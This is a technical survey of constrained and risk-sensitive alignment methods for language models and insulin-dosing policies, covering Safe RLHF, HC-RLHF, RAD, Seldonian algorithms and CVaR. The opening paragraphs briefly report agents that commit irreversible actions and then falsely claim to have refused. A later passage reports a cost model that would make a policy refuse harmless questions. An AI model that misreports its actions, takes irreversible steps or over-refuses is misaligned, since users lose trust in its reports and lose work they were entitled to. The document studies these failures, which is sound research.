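Recent tests suggest that agents often recognise an irreversible action too late. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that commit an irreversible action and then claim to have refused. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on ambiguous requests, including irreversible cancellations. In one condition, the model Qwen3.5-27B mentioned another item that matched the request in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through, in 63% of the runs in which it acted.

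*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses an artificial rule to isolate the problem. The agent can travel back in time once and change something, but whatever it has already read in a record stays true. In one story, a dance can go ahead only if a dragon head was on the van. The agent can go back and load it, unless it has looked at a photo showing the head left behind. Looking at the photo first lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%. Five models each played 30 such stories 12 times.

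| Model | Read the harmful record | Succeeded (best possible: 91%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |

Most of the models seemed to understand the rule. After reading a record that blocked the change they needed, Haiku and Luna attempted the change anyway in 5% and 2% of cases. Sonnet tried in 39%, but nearly always said that it would fail. The models could work out the consequence afterward but often didn't consider it beforehand. Reading a file seldom removes an option in real life, so these rates are a poor guide to how often agents delete things rashly.

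Reminders helped every model that had trouble except GPT-4o-mini. Adding one sentence to the rule, saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible, cut harmful reads by a third for Luna and by half for Haiku and Sonnet. Attaching the same sentence to every record lowered their rates to 6%, 3% and 1%, respectively, about as much as notes that named exactly what each record would block. The three models still read the records they needed.

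If this carries over to real tools, a warning beside each risky tool would work better than a general instruction to be careful. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agent actions into reversibility classes, which could supply such warnings. Reversibility labels are hardest to apply to general-purpose tools. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* notes that a system can require approval for an exact shell command but can't infer from the command which files it will delete.

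## Choosing between a penalty and a constraint

A penalty sets how much a harm counts against the reward, so someone has to decide how many hours at 250 mg/dL are as bad as one severe episode. A constraint limits how often the harm may happen, which requires deciding how many episodes are tolerable. Clinicians are used to deciding what is tolerable, and the ADA committee's goals for time spent in hypoglycaemia are limits of this kind.

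Penalties and constraints are closely related, because a limit on harm implies a certain penalty, and any penalty leads to some rate of harm. A designer who states only one of these numbers should work out the other and check that it is acceptable.

### How a limit implies a price

Let R(π) be the average benefit of a policy π, C(π) its average cost and d the limit. The constrained objective is

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

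Its Lagrangian replaces the limit with a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose intensive dosing gives a patient a benefit of 10 and causes four episodes of low blood sugar a month, cautious dosing gives a benefit of 6 and causes one episode, and the constraint limits the average to two episodes per patient. If a share p of patients gets intensive dosing, the average is 4p + (1 − p), which reaches two at p = 1/3. The best policy within the limit therefore gives intensive dosing to a third of patients and cautious dosing to the rest, for an average benefit of about 7.3.

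The multiplier is the price at which the two doses are equally good:

10 − 4λ = 6 − λ, so λ = 4/3

It also shows how much a tighter limit reduces the average benefit. Lowering the limit from 2 to 1.5 episodes reduces the benefit by 0.5 × 4/3, or about 0.7.

With a plain penalty, R(π) − λC(π), no value of λ makes this mix score higher than every other. If λ is below 4/3, intensive dosing for everyone scores highest, and if λ is above 4/3, cautious dosing for everyone does. If λ is exactly 4/3, all mixes score the same, including those that break the limit.

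The two objectives do agree in a weaker sense. For a given λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian is the larger of 10 − 2λ (intensive) and 6 + λ (cautious). That maximum is lowest at λ = 4/3, where both equal about 7.3, the best benefit within the limit. This match, called strong duality, holds if policies can be mixed and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

The jump between extremes disappears in most language-model training, because the objective also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that the best policy then multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional to

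e^((r − λc)/β)

where r is the reward, c the cost and β the strength of the pull towards the starting model. The average cost now falls smoothly as the price rises. If the dosing policy starts from an even split and β is 1, the share on intensive dosing is 73% at a price of 1, 33% at 1.56 and 12% at 2. A price of 1.56 therefore gives exactly the 1:2 mix.

### Where a limit goes wrong

A constraint does not reward reducing harm below the limit. If one dose brings a benefit of 10 with two episodes and another brings 9.9 with none, the first scores higher under the constraint, while the second scores higher under any penalty above 0.05 per episode. A constraint can also sacrifice far too much benefit to stay within the limit. If intensive dosing brought a benefit of 1,000 instead of 10, the limit would still keep two thirds of patients off it.

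It therefore makes sense to use both a penalty, based on how bad patients say an episode is, and a limit as a backstop. The limit's multiplier shows whether the two are consistent. If one unit of benefit means ten fewer hours at 250 mg/dL, a multiplier of 4/3 makes an episode equivalent to about 13 of those hours. If patients say an episode is as bad as 50 hours, the limit is too loose, and everyone should get cautious dosing.

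The average also does not show which patients bear the harm. In the 1:2 mix, one patient in three has four episodes a month, twice the limit, while the other two have one each. Rotating everyone between the two doses would spread the episodes evenly, but the objective gives both arrangements the same score. The difference matters because repeated lows blunt the warning symptoms of later ones. Applying the limit to each patient's own dose would put everyone on cautious dosing and reduce the average benefit from 7.3 to 6.

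### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought constraints into the training of language models from human feedback to address the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal and much more harmful. A rater who can give only one verdict has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and the data don't record how the rater did so.

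Dai and colleagues instead had raters rank responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Raters also labelled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and unsafe otherwise. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a separate cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings. The safety labels set the cost model's zero point. Splitting the question also made raters more consistent, with 69% agreement on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference.

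Ideally no response would have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so the researchers limited the average cost instead. Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the language model on reward minus λ times cost. The second adjusts the multiplier, using a step size α:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

The penalty weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. With λ = 1, α = 0.04 and an average cost five points over the limit, one update raises λ to about 1.22.

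The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Raters judged 53% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's, and they also found the final model more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also used new prompts and newly fitted models.

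A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Training neglected harm at low weights and helpfulness at high ones. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF. This is good evidence that adjusting the weight is practical, but weak evidence that a constraint is better in principle, because some fixed weight should do about as well if strong duality roughly holds. The test may have missed that weight, since the seven were widely spaced, with none between 2 and 5. A weight that suits an untrained model may also be too high once most of the model's answers are safe.

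### Safe responses that offset unsafe ones

A limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe.

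*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) combines DPO with an adjustable penalty for harm, which takes less computation than reinforcement learning. It tests penalty weights of 0.4 and 1 against a limit of zero on the average harm score, and prefers 0.4 because it earned more reward (4.26 against 2.90) and still met the limit. At that weight, the average harm score was −0.58, with a spread of 16.70. If that spread is a standard deviation and the scores are roughly normal, about 49% of the responses were on the unsafe side of zero, compared with about 22% at a weight of 1.

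Peng and colleagues replace each cost c with max(c, 0), so a safe response counts as zero however safe it is. The penalty then falls only on unsafe responses, and its weight rises as long as the model produces any. In one experiment, they started from a model that already met the limit on average cost, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training against the average cost did not make the model any safer, while training against the rectified costs reduced the number of unsafe responses.

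| Starting model and method | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, rectified | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

The cost model in the second column also guided the training, so GPT-4's ratings are the better test. The rectified method does clearly better on both measures, but GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of its responses unsafe. The GPT-4 evaluation used a partly different set of prompts.

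Rectified costs suit language models better than insulin dosing. A language model can always refuse, so a policy with no unsafe responses at least exists. With insulin, every dosing choice carries some risk. If no policy can bring the rectified cost to zero, the weight on that cost keeps rising, and the objective has the same problem as one with an infinite penalty. Peng and colleagues prevent this by capping the weight. Once the weight reaches the cap, however, the method is an ordinary penalty on unsafe responses, and the designer's choice of cap sets the tradeoff between reward and safety.

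### Multipliers that don't settle

In the dosing example, suppose the multiplier rises or falls after each round by a small step times the gap between the number of episodes and the limit. When everyone gets intensive dosing, there are four episodes, two over the limit, so the multiplier rises two steps per round. Once it passes 4/3, the best policy switches to cautious dosing. That leads to one episode, one under the limit, so the multiplier falls one step per round until the policy switches back. The policy spends about one round on intensive dosing for every two on cautious dosing. Averaged over training, this is the optimal mix, but the final policy gives everyone either intensive or cautious dosing.

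Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's guarantee for an adjustable multiplier covers only the average over training, and nobody can usefully average the successive versions of a large model. The pull towards the starting model should dampen swings during training, but it doesn't guarantee that the last version meets the limit.

They propose a fixed price that applies only to the excess over the limit:

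maximise R(π) − λ × max(C(π) − d, 0)

| Price per episode | Plain penalty picks | Penalty on the excess picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intensive for all (benefit 10, 4 episodes) | Intensive for all (benefit 10, 4 episodes) |
| 2 | Cautious for all (benefit 6, 1 episode) | The 1:2 mix (benefit 7.3, 2 episodes) |
| 10 | Cautious for all (benefit 6, 1 episode) | The 1:2 mix (benefit 7.3, 2 episodes) |

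With this objective, the designer needs only a high enough penalty weight, not exactly the right one. Pandit and colleagues prove that if every reward has magnitude at most R_max, a weight of at least R_max/ε keeps average harm at most ε above the limit, and the policy earns at least as much reward as the best one that obeys the limit. The proof also assumes that this best policy has a non-negative reward. The bound is very conservative. For a benefit of at most 10 and a tolerance of 0.1 episodes, it requires a weight of 100, although any weight above 4/3 would work.

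Fixing the penalty weight at 30 put every response in the safe region but made many much less helpful, although in theory a weight higher than necessary is harmless. One likely reason is that training estimates the average cost from small batches, some of which exceed the limit by chance and trigger the penalty. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, about half of the responses to jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around safety training, remained unsafe.

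On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the method gave 106 safe responses, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, though Pandit and colleagues scored the responses with their own cost model. In 1,172 human comparisons with Safe RLHF, it won about 59% on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half. The two methods differed in their cost models as well as their penalties, so these results don't isolate the effect of the penalty. The fixed penalty also leaves safety compensation in place, since it still limits an average. Pandit and colleagues chose to limit the average because they expect limits on each response to make training brittle.

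### Setting the price after training

Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and apply the cost when it answers. The model writes several responses, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. To find λ, they sample responses to a small set of prompts and calculate the average cost that each value of λ would produce. The average cost never increases as λ rises, so a simple search finds the lowest λ that meets the limit.

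For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this penalty weight was 0.6. Lower weights led to violations of the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness for little extra safety. Safe RLHF still achieved the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the methods tested. This is unsurprising, because choosing among responses can't help when all of them are bad.

A second evaluation, in which GPT-4o-mini graded the chosen responses, is harder to interpret. Its scores hardly differed between penalty weights of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues point out that its helpfulness and harmlessness grades were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the dedicated reward and cost models), so it may have been grading general quality. That is plausible, but the differences the cost model measures may also be too slight for an outside judge to detect.

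For insulin dosing, the main advantage would be that a clinician could raise the penalty the same day a patient loses the warning symptoms of low blood sugar, without retraining the policy. The limit would still hold only for situations like those in the calibration set, and the patient's situation may no longer be like them once their body has changed.

### What a limit means on a learned scale

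A limit such as "at most two episodes a month" has a clear meaning. Safe RLHF limited the average cost to at most −3 in its last two rounds, but that number has no clear meaning because the unit of cost comes from how consistently raters ranked responses. If every cost were doubled, the same limit of −3 would be looser.

A limit of zero avoids that problem because doubling every cost leaves the limit at zero and only halves the multiplier. But a cost model can get every label and ranking right and still get the average cost wrong, as with the heavy-tailed costs that PbCRL tries to correct. If it scores safe responses too low, the policy can make many more of its responses unsafe before the average cost reaches the limit.

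The zero point can also shift when the prompts change. Pandit and colleagues collected 1,000 Safe RLHF responses to prompts that included many sensitive but legitimate questions. The Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 of the responses safe, while human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. A policy constrained by that model's zero point would refuse to give many answers that people consider harmless.

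Pandit and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the comparisons. In their example, a response labeled safe repeatedly loses to an even safer one, which has a cost of −0.9. With two comparisons for every label, the best fit gives the first response a cost of about +0.1, on the unsafe side. This argument is weaker than their data, because in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison includes the labels of both responses. With equal numbers of comparisons and labels, the same calculation gives a cost of −0.45, which is still safe.

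A designer can make the limit meaningful again by stating it as something people can count, such as the share of responses that raters label unsafe, and then adjusting the threshold until fresh labels match that limit. For insulin, a simulator can count minutes below 54 mg/dL without a learned cost. Giving each harm its own limit and multiplier also avoids an exchange rate between harms. A single limit on a combined severity score still needs one, because the score fixes how many mild lows equal one coma.

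### When harm from treatment counts for more

So far, a death has counted the same whether treatment caused it or failed to prevent it, but many doctors and patients would disagree with that. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it.

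They define harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)

Benefit is defined like harm, but with the two utilities swapped, and benefit minus harm equals the ordinary gain in expected utility. Suppose survival has a utility of 1 and the default is no treatment. Treatment 1 then has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so the ordinary gain is 0.3 for both. An agent with harm aversion k subtracts an extra k times the harm, so it accepts one unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + k units of benefit. With any positive k, the agent prefers treatment 1.

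Giving no insulin is an unsuitable default for someone with type 1 diabetes, just as it was an unsuitable baseline for measuring lost possibilities. Richens and colleagues also allow a standard clinical policy as the default. An overdose then counts as harm if the person's usual dose would have avoided it.

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, ask how to learn such a policy from data. They sort patients by what would happen with and without treatment, and value treating each group relative to leaving it untreated. Leaving out the cost of the treatment itself, the values are:

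| | Survives untreated | Dies untreated |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives treated** | Harmless: 0 | Useful: +g |
| **Dies treated** | Harmful: −l | Useless: 0 |

The utility is asymmetric if l is larger than g. The difficulty is that nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so even a perfect randomised trial doesn't show how many patients belong in each cell. It shows only the two survival rates, m₁ with treatment and m₀ without, and these give bounds:

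max(0, m₀ − m₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(m₀, 1 − m₁)

For both treatments above, m₀ is 0.5 and m₁ is 0.8, so the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 20%. Richens and colleagues could give exact shares of 0 and 10% only because they assumed they knew how each treatment works.

Suppose causing a death is three times as bad as failing to prevent one. Treatment is then worthwhile if it harms fewer than 15% of patients, but the trial can't establish whether it does. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which depends on the comparison used. Withholding treatment is safest if the comparison is never treating anyone, because it can't do worse than that. If the comparison is the best decision given the true share of patients harmed, treating is safer because it loses at most 0.1, while withholding could lose 0.3. When they applied the method to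 right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the learned rules varied substantially with both the utilities and the comparison.

*Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) extends the second comparison to outcomes with several grades. Its rule uses the midpoint of the bounds on the chance of benefit. In the survival example, the midpoint of the bounds on the share harmed is 10%, which is below the 15% threshold, so the patient gets the treatment.

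Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to the harm a treatment causes biases the policy towards inaction. Suppose a treatment saves 30 patients in every 100 and kills 12 who would have lived. With a weight of three, the harm counts as 36 against a benefit of 30, so the policy withholds the treatment and 18 more people die. No patient knows beforehand which group they belong to, so anyone who only wants to survive would choose to be treated. For insulin, the same bias would produce more high glucose and probably more ketoacidosis. Defenders of "do no harm" can reply that a doctor is responsible for the 12 deaths in a way that nobody is responsible for the 30. But a weight of three accepts extra deaths for the sake of that distinction, and patients should be the ones to decide whether to accept them.

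Sawant and Stensrud (2025) also object, in *Counterfactual Harm*, that minimising the share of patients harmed can rank three or more options in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis trials, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The circle arises because counting patients treats being spared a side effect the same as being saved from death.

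Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities, which randomised trials can estimate and which always give a consistent ranking. They show that assigning different utilities to the same six outcomes can put the three treatments in any order, so the designer still needs an exchange rate. Their objection applies less to Richens and colleagues' measure, which takes the size of each harm into account. If the default stays fixed, this measure gives every action one score, so the ranking can't be circular.

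In principle, a glucose simulator lets a designer see outcomes that can't be observed in a real patient. The designer can rerun the same virtual patient with the same meals and sensor noise, change only the dose, and identify and count the episodes of low blood sugar that the policy caused. These results are only as accurate as the simulator. Even with an accurate simulator, adding a harm-aversion weight would count the same moral view twice if raters already judged overdoses more harshly than neglect.

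## Limiting rare severe outcomes

A limit on average harm can allow rare catastrophes. Suppose policy A causes 1 unit of harm every day, while policy B causes 100 units on 1% of days and none on the rest. Both average 1 unit per day. Over the worst 5% of days, however, A averages 1 unit and B averages 20, because B causes 100 units on a fifth of those days.

This second figure is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If Q(q) is the cost that a share q of days stay at or below, the CVaR over the worst share α is

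CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ Q(q) dq, from q = 1 − α to q = 1

### What each measure catches and misses

A *chance constraint* limits how often the cost x may exceed a threshold c:

P(x > c) ≤ ε

*Entropic risk* gives large costs exponentially more influence:

(1/θ) × ln E[e^(θx)]

This is the same formula as the best estimate under LINEX loss, and a larger θ makes it more sensitive to extremes. Adding a policy C that causes a loss of 10,000 on one day in 10,000 and none otherwise shows how the measures differ.

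| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of days | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Chance of a cost above 50 | 0% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.01 | 1 | 1.7 | 9,079 |

CVaR separates A from B but not B from C. It gives every day in the worst 5% twenty times its usual weight, so a coma counts no more relative to an ordinary bad night than it did in the average. The chance constraint favours C over B because it ignores how far a cost exceeds the threshold. It works best when the threshold marks a specific event, such as a low that requires someone else's help. Entropic risk responds to the size of the worst cost, but θ depends on the units. Doubling every cost would raise B's entropic risk from 1.7 to 6.2. This dependence on units is a serious weakness when a learned model sets them.

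*First-order stochastic dominance* compares whole cost distributions. One policy dominates another if its cost is no more likely to exceed any given threshold and is less likely to exceed at least one. The dominant policy is at least as good on all four measures in the table, whatever the values of α, c and θ. But often neither policy dominates. For example, B's cost exceeds 0.5 less often than A's but exceeds 50 more often. Neither policy dominates in the other two pairs either.

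Chance constraints and dominance suit costs learned from comparisons because they depend only on the order of outcomes and, for a chance constraint, on where the threshold falls. CVaR and entropic risk also depend on how large the costs are. Suppose raters unanimously judge B's bad days to be worse, and the cost model therefore scores them at 5 instead of 100. B's CVaR falls from 20 to 1, the same as A's, and its average falls to 0.05. Switching to another tail measure would not recover the lost severity, because it would be computed from the same scores.

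A designer also has to decide whether "the worst 5%" means days or patients. If B's bad days are spread evenly across patients, each patient has three or four a year, and the worst-off 5% have a yearly cost of 400. If the bad days all fall on 1% of patients, who have one every day, the worst-off 5% have an average yearly cost of 7,300. The CVaR over days is 20 in both cases.

### Chance and doubt

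The harm from a dose can be uncertain for two reasons. The same dose may lead to a quiet night or a severe low. Or the outcome may be clear, but raters have compared too few nights like it to tell how bad they would consider it. More comparisons reduce the second kind of uncertainty but not the first.

The measures above account for chance but assume that how bad each outcome is is already known. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, also account for uncertainty about the reward. They treat each comparison as a vote for or against a record. A record that won three of four votes has the same winning rate as one that won 75 of 100, but the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.19 with four votes and 0.04 with 100. Their reward model therefore produces a range of possible rewards, and the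 policy maximises the average over the worst share of returns. This method outperformed earlier ones on mazes and simulated robots, especially in the worst cases.

Because one distribution combines the two kinds of uncertainty, the policy avoids unfamiliar situations as well as dangerous ones, even when a few more comparisons would show that the unfamiliar ones are harmless. Counting votes also works poorly for extreme harms. If a coma loses all 1,000 of its comparisons, its estimated win rate has very little spread, so its reward looks certain even though unanimous votes can't show how bad a coma is.

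The policy's average cost is also uncertain. Even if the cost of every outcome is known, a few months of data may happen to contain unusually few lows. Seldonian algorithms address this problem.

### The Seldonian diabetes experiment

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, place the safety requirement on the learning algorithm:

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

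Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns, and g is positive if that policy behaves in the unwanted way. The user chooses g and δ. With δ = 5%, the algorithm may return a bad policy for at most one dataset in 20, which is different from allowing 5% of days to be bad.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on a standard formula for insulin at meals:

dose = (glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrate / CR

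CF and CR are personal settings that a doctor normally estimates and adjusts every three to six months. The insulin dose for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate is 6 units with a CR of 10 and about 7.1 units with a CR of 8.5.

The patient was one virtual adult in the Virginia-Padua simulator, who ate three meals a day of random size at random times. The researchers assumed that a doctor had proposed a CR between 8.5 and 11 and a CF between 10 and 15. This range included nearly ideal settings, with a CR of about 10, and dangerous ones, with a CR near 8.5. Each day, the simulation drew one pair of settings at random.

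For a glucose reading x in mmol/L, the reward was

−(x − 6)²/5 if x is below 6, and −(x − 6)²/10 otherwise

A reading of 6 mmol/L is about 108 mg/dL. The researchers defined the unwanted behaviour using only this formula's penalty for low readings. They counted a new policy as unacceptable if its average penalty for these readings was worse than under the doctor's range.

The algorithm could choose among 27 smaller ranges, each covering a quarter of the doctor's range. It predicted how well each would do from the recorded days whose settings fell inside it, about 45 of 180. A model of a similar virtual patient helped reduce the noise in these predictions.

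The algorithm then ran a statistical test on each candidate, comparing a pessimistic bound on its low-glucose score with an optimistic bound for the doctor's range. A candidate passed only if its pessimistic bound was at least as good. Because the algorithm calculated 28 bounds from the same data, it divided the 5% error allowance among them, leaving about 0.18% each. It then returned the passing candidate with the highest predicted reward. If none passed, it returned "No Solution Found" and the doctor's range stayed in use.

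The standard algorithm used for comparison worked the same way but skipped the test, so it always returned a new policy. With little data, that policy often increased hypoglycaemia, even though the reward penalised low readings. Across 200 simulated trials, the Seldonian algorithm never increased hypoglycaemia. It sometimes returned a new policy after a month of data, frequently after 100 to 150 days, and nearly always after six months.

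The rival method's reward was poor. It penalises an hour at 250 mg/dL about 3.4 times as much as an hour at 54, because 250 is much further from the ideal reading. Most of the method's failures with less data, however, probably came from noisy estimates, which the test is designed to address. With about 75 days of data and the same reward, at least 95% of the rival method's policies did not increase hypoglycaemia. In this experiment, the test's added safety delayed new policies by roughly one to two and a half months.

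The result is encouraging, but it comes from one virtual patient, and 200 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. The researchers warn that more hypoglycaemia could triple five-year mortality, but that figure is for severe hypoglycaemia, while their measure counts any reading below 108 mg/dL.

The measure is also an average, so it would not distinguish policy A from policy B. But the framework also lets a user score each day −1 if it included a severe episode and 0 otherwise, and a variant of the algorithm limits how often such days may occur. This approach combines a chance constraint with a statistical test.

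### HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this approach to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, begins like Safe RLHF, with separate models for reward and cost, but trains the language model under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ

The extra term allows for sampling error and for the many versions of the model that training tries out. The finished model then has to pass a test on prompts kept aside for the purpose. For m prompts, with average cost x̄ and standard deviation s, the upper bound on average cost is

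x̄ + t × s/√m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ. If the bound is above τ, the algorithm reports "No Solution Found".

Under the theorem, the probability that the algorithm returns a model whose average learned cost exceeds τ is at most δ. This assumes that the average over the test prompts follows a normal distribution and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee weakens if users rephrase harmful requests or rare ones become common.

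With δ = 10%, none of 30 trials on a small model returned an unsafe model. The trials resampled the same data, so they are weaker evidence than 30 independent trials, which would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the 10% guarantee. Every candidate passed the test, so we can't tell from these trials whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

A second experiment tested five safety limits, from 0 down to −12, with one trial at each. HC-RLHF's model met all five, while Safe RLHF's failed to meet the two strictest, −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. It also judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. A stricter safety limit shouldn't make a model more helpful, so some other difference in training may have contributed.

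The guarantee has two gaps. The first is that it limits the average cost, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. If 99% of a model's responses have a cost of −3 and the other 1% have a cost of 100, the upper bound on the average cost from 4,000 test prompts would typically be about −1.8, and the model would pass a limit of zero.

The second gap is that the cost scale has no fixed zero point. HC-RLHF fits its cost model only to comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF also uses. The theorem still holds for the fitted costs, but a cost limit of zero may not match what people consider safe.

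### RAD

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on average cost with one based on stochastic dominance. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the trained model's costs with those of a reference model at every quantile:

gain = ∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq

Training requires this gain to be at least κ. The designer can also weight the quantiles. Equal weights give the average cost, and putting all the weight on the worst 10% gives CVaR. Both belong to a family called *spectral risk measures*, which also includes measures whose weights rise smoothly towards the worst outcomes.

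The requirement is weaker than dominance because it counts only the quantiles where the new model is better. Suppose A is the reference policy and B is the new one. B's cost is 1 lower than A's on 99% of days, so the gain is 0.99 and B satisfies the requirement with a κ of 0.9. But B's CVaR over the worst 5% of days is 20 times A's. Weighting only the worst 10% of days doesn't prevent this, because the gain is then 0.9, which still meets κ, while the uncounted loss is 9.9.

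The theorem accounts for this by including the loss:

new risk ≤ reference risk − κ + loss

RAD therefore guarantees an improvement of κ only if the loss falls to zero. Chittepu and colleagues say the loss typically approaches zero near the end of training. But in their main comparisons with other models, they don't report the loss separately, only the gain minus the loss.

The table below shows results for five of the seven weightings used to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column gives GPT-4o-mini's evaluations of responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training.

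| Method | Safe responses, by the cost model | Less harmful / more harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 40% |
| RAD, one high quantile | 88% | 40% / 32% |
| RAD, CVaR over worst 10% | 97% | 29% / 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% / 20% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30% / 21% |

The CVaR version had lower costs than Safe RLHF in the worst 10% of responses but a higher average cost. It was designed to make this trade-off, and the result is good evidence that the weighting affects the tail. Its helpfulness score from the reward model was also lower than Safe RLHF's, while the exponential and power versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

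The evidence for greater safety overall is more mixed. Chittepu and colleagues describe the increase in safe responses as consistent, but two of the versions in the table produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF. The CVaR version's lead on HarmBench is small compared with the variation across its three training runs. RAD and Safe RLHF also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the dominance requirement may not explain all of the differences.

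RAD avoids HC-RLHF's problem with the zero point, because a constant added to every cost cancels out when RAD compares two models. But κ still depends on the learned scale, and the result depends on the reference, so a model that improves greatly on a dangerous reference can still be dangerous. Chittepu and colleagues returned to a limit on average cost in later work on choosing among finished responses.

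### Risk-aware preference learning

The methods above learn a cost and then constrain it. Related methods learn a reward from comparisons and maximise its CVaR directly. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill et al., 2024) analyses two ways to do this when raters judge only whole episodes.

*Static* CVaR averages the worst total outcomes, while *nested* CVaR works backwards from the last step and averages the worst outcomes at each one. Suppose each of two nights has an independent 10% chance of causing 10 units of harm. The worst 10% of two-night totals average 11. Nested CVaR is 20, because it takes the worst 10% of second nights and then the worst 10% of first nights. Over seven nights it is 70, a total that would occur on average once in ten million weeks. Nested CVaR is easier to compute step by step, whereas the best policy under static CVaR may depend on everything that has happened so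 far. But static CVaR is easier to interpret, and a dosing policy that minimised nested CVaR could withhold far too much insulin.

Zhao and colleagues prove an upper bound on their algorithm's average shortfall from the best policy, and this bound shrinks towards zero as the algorithm sees more episodes. The bound is proportional to 1/α, so it is twenty times as large for the worst 5% of outcomes as for the plain average. For nested CVaR, it also grows as the rarest reachable state becomes rarer. If a policy reaches some state in only one episode in 59,000, the bound is multiplied by about 243, and offsetting that takes 59,000 times as many episodes. They show that this dependence is unavoidable in some problems.

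The proofs assume that reward is a linear function of known features, that the formula linking rewards to raters' choices is known, and that total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With the ordinary logistic function, this scaling implies that at least 27% of raters would prefer a coma to a perfect night. A steeper function avoids this implausible result, but it makes the raters' answers nearly unanimous again. The algorithm had lower regret than the algorithms it was compared with in tests on a four-state problem and a simulated running robot, but neither test involved rare harms judged by people.

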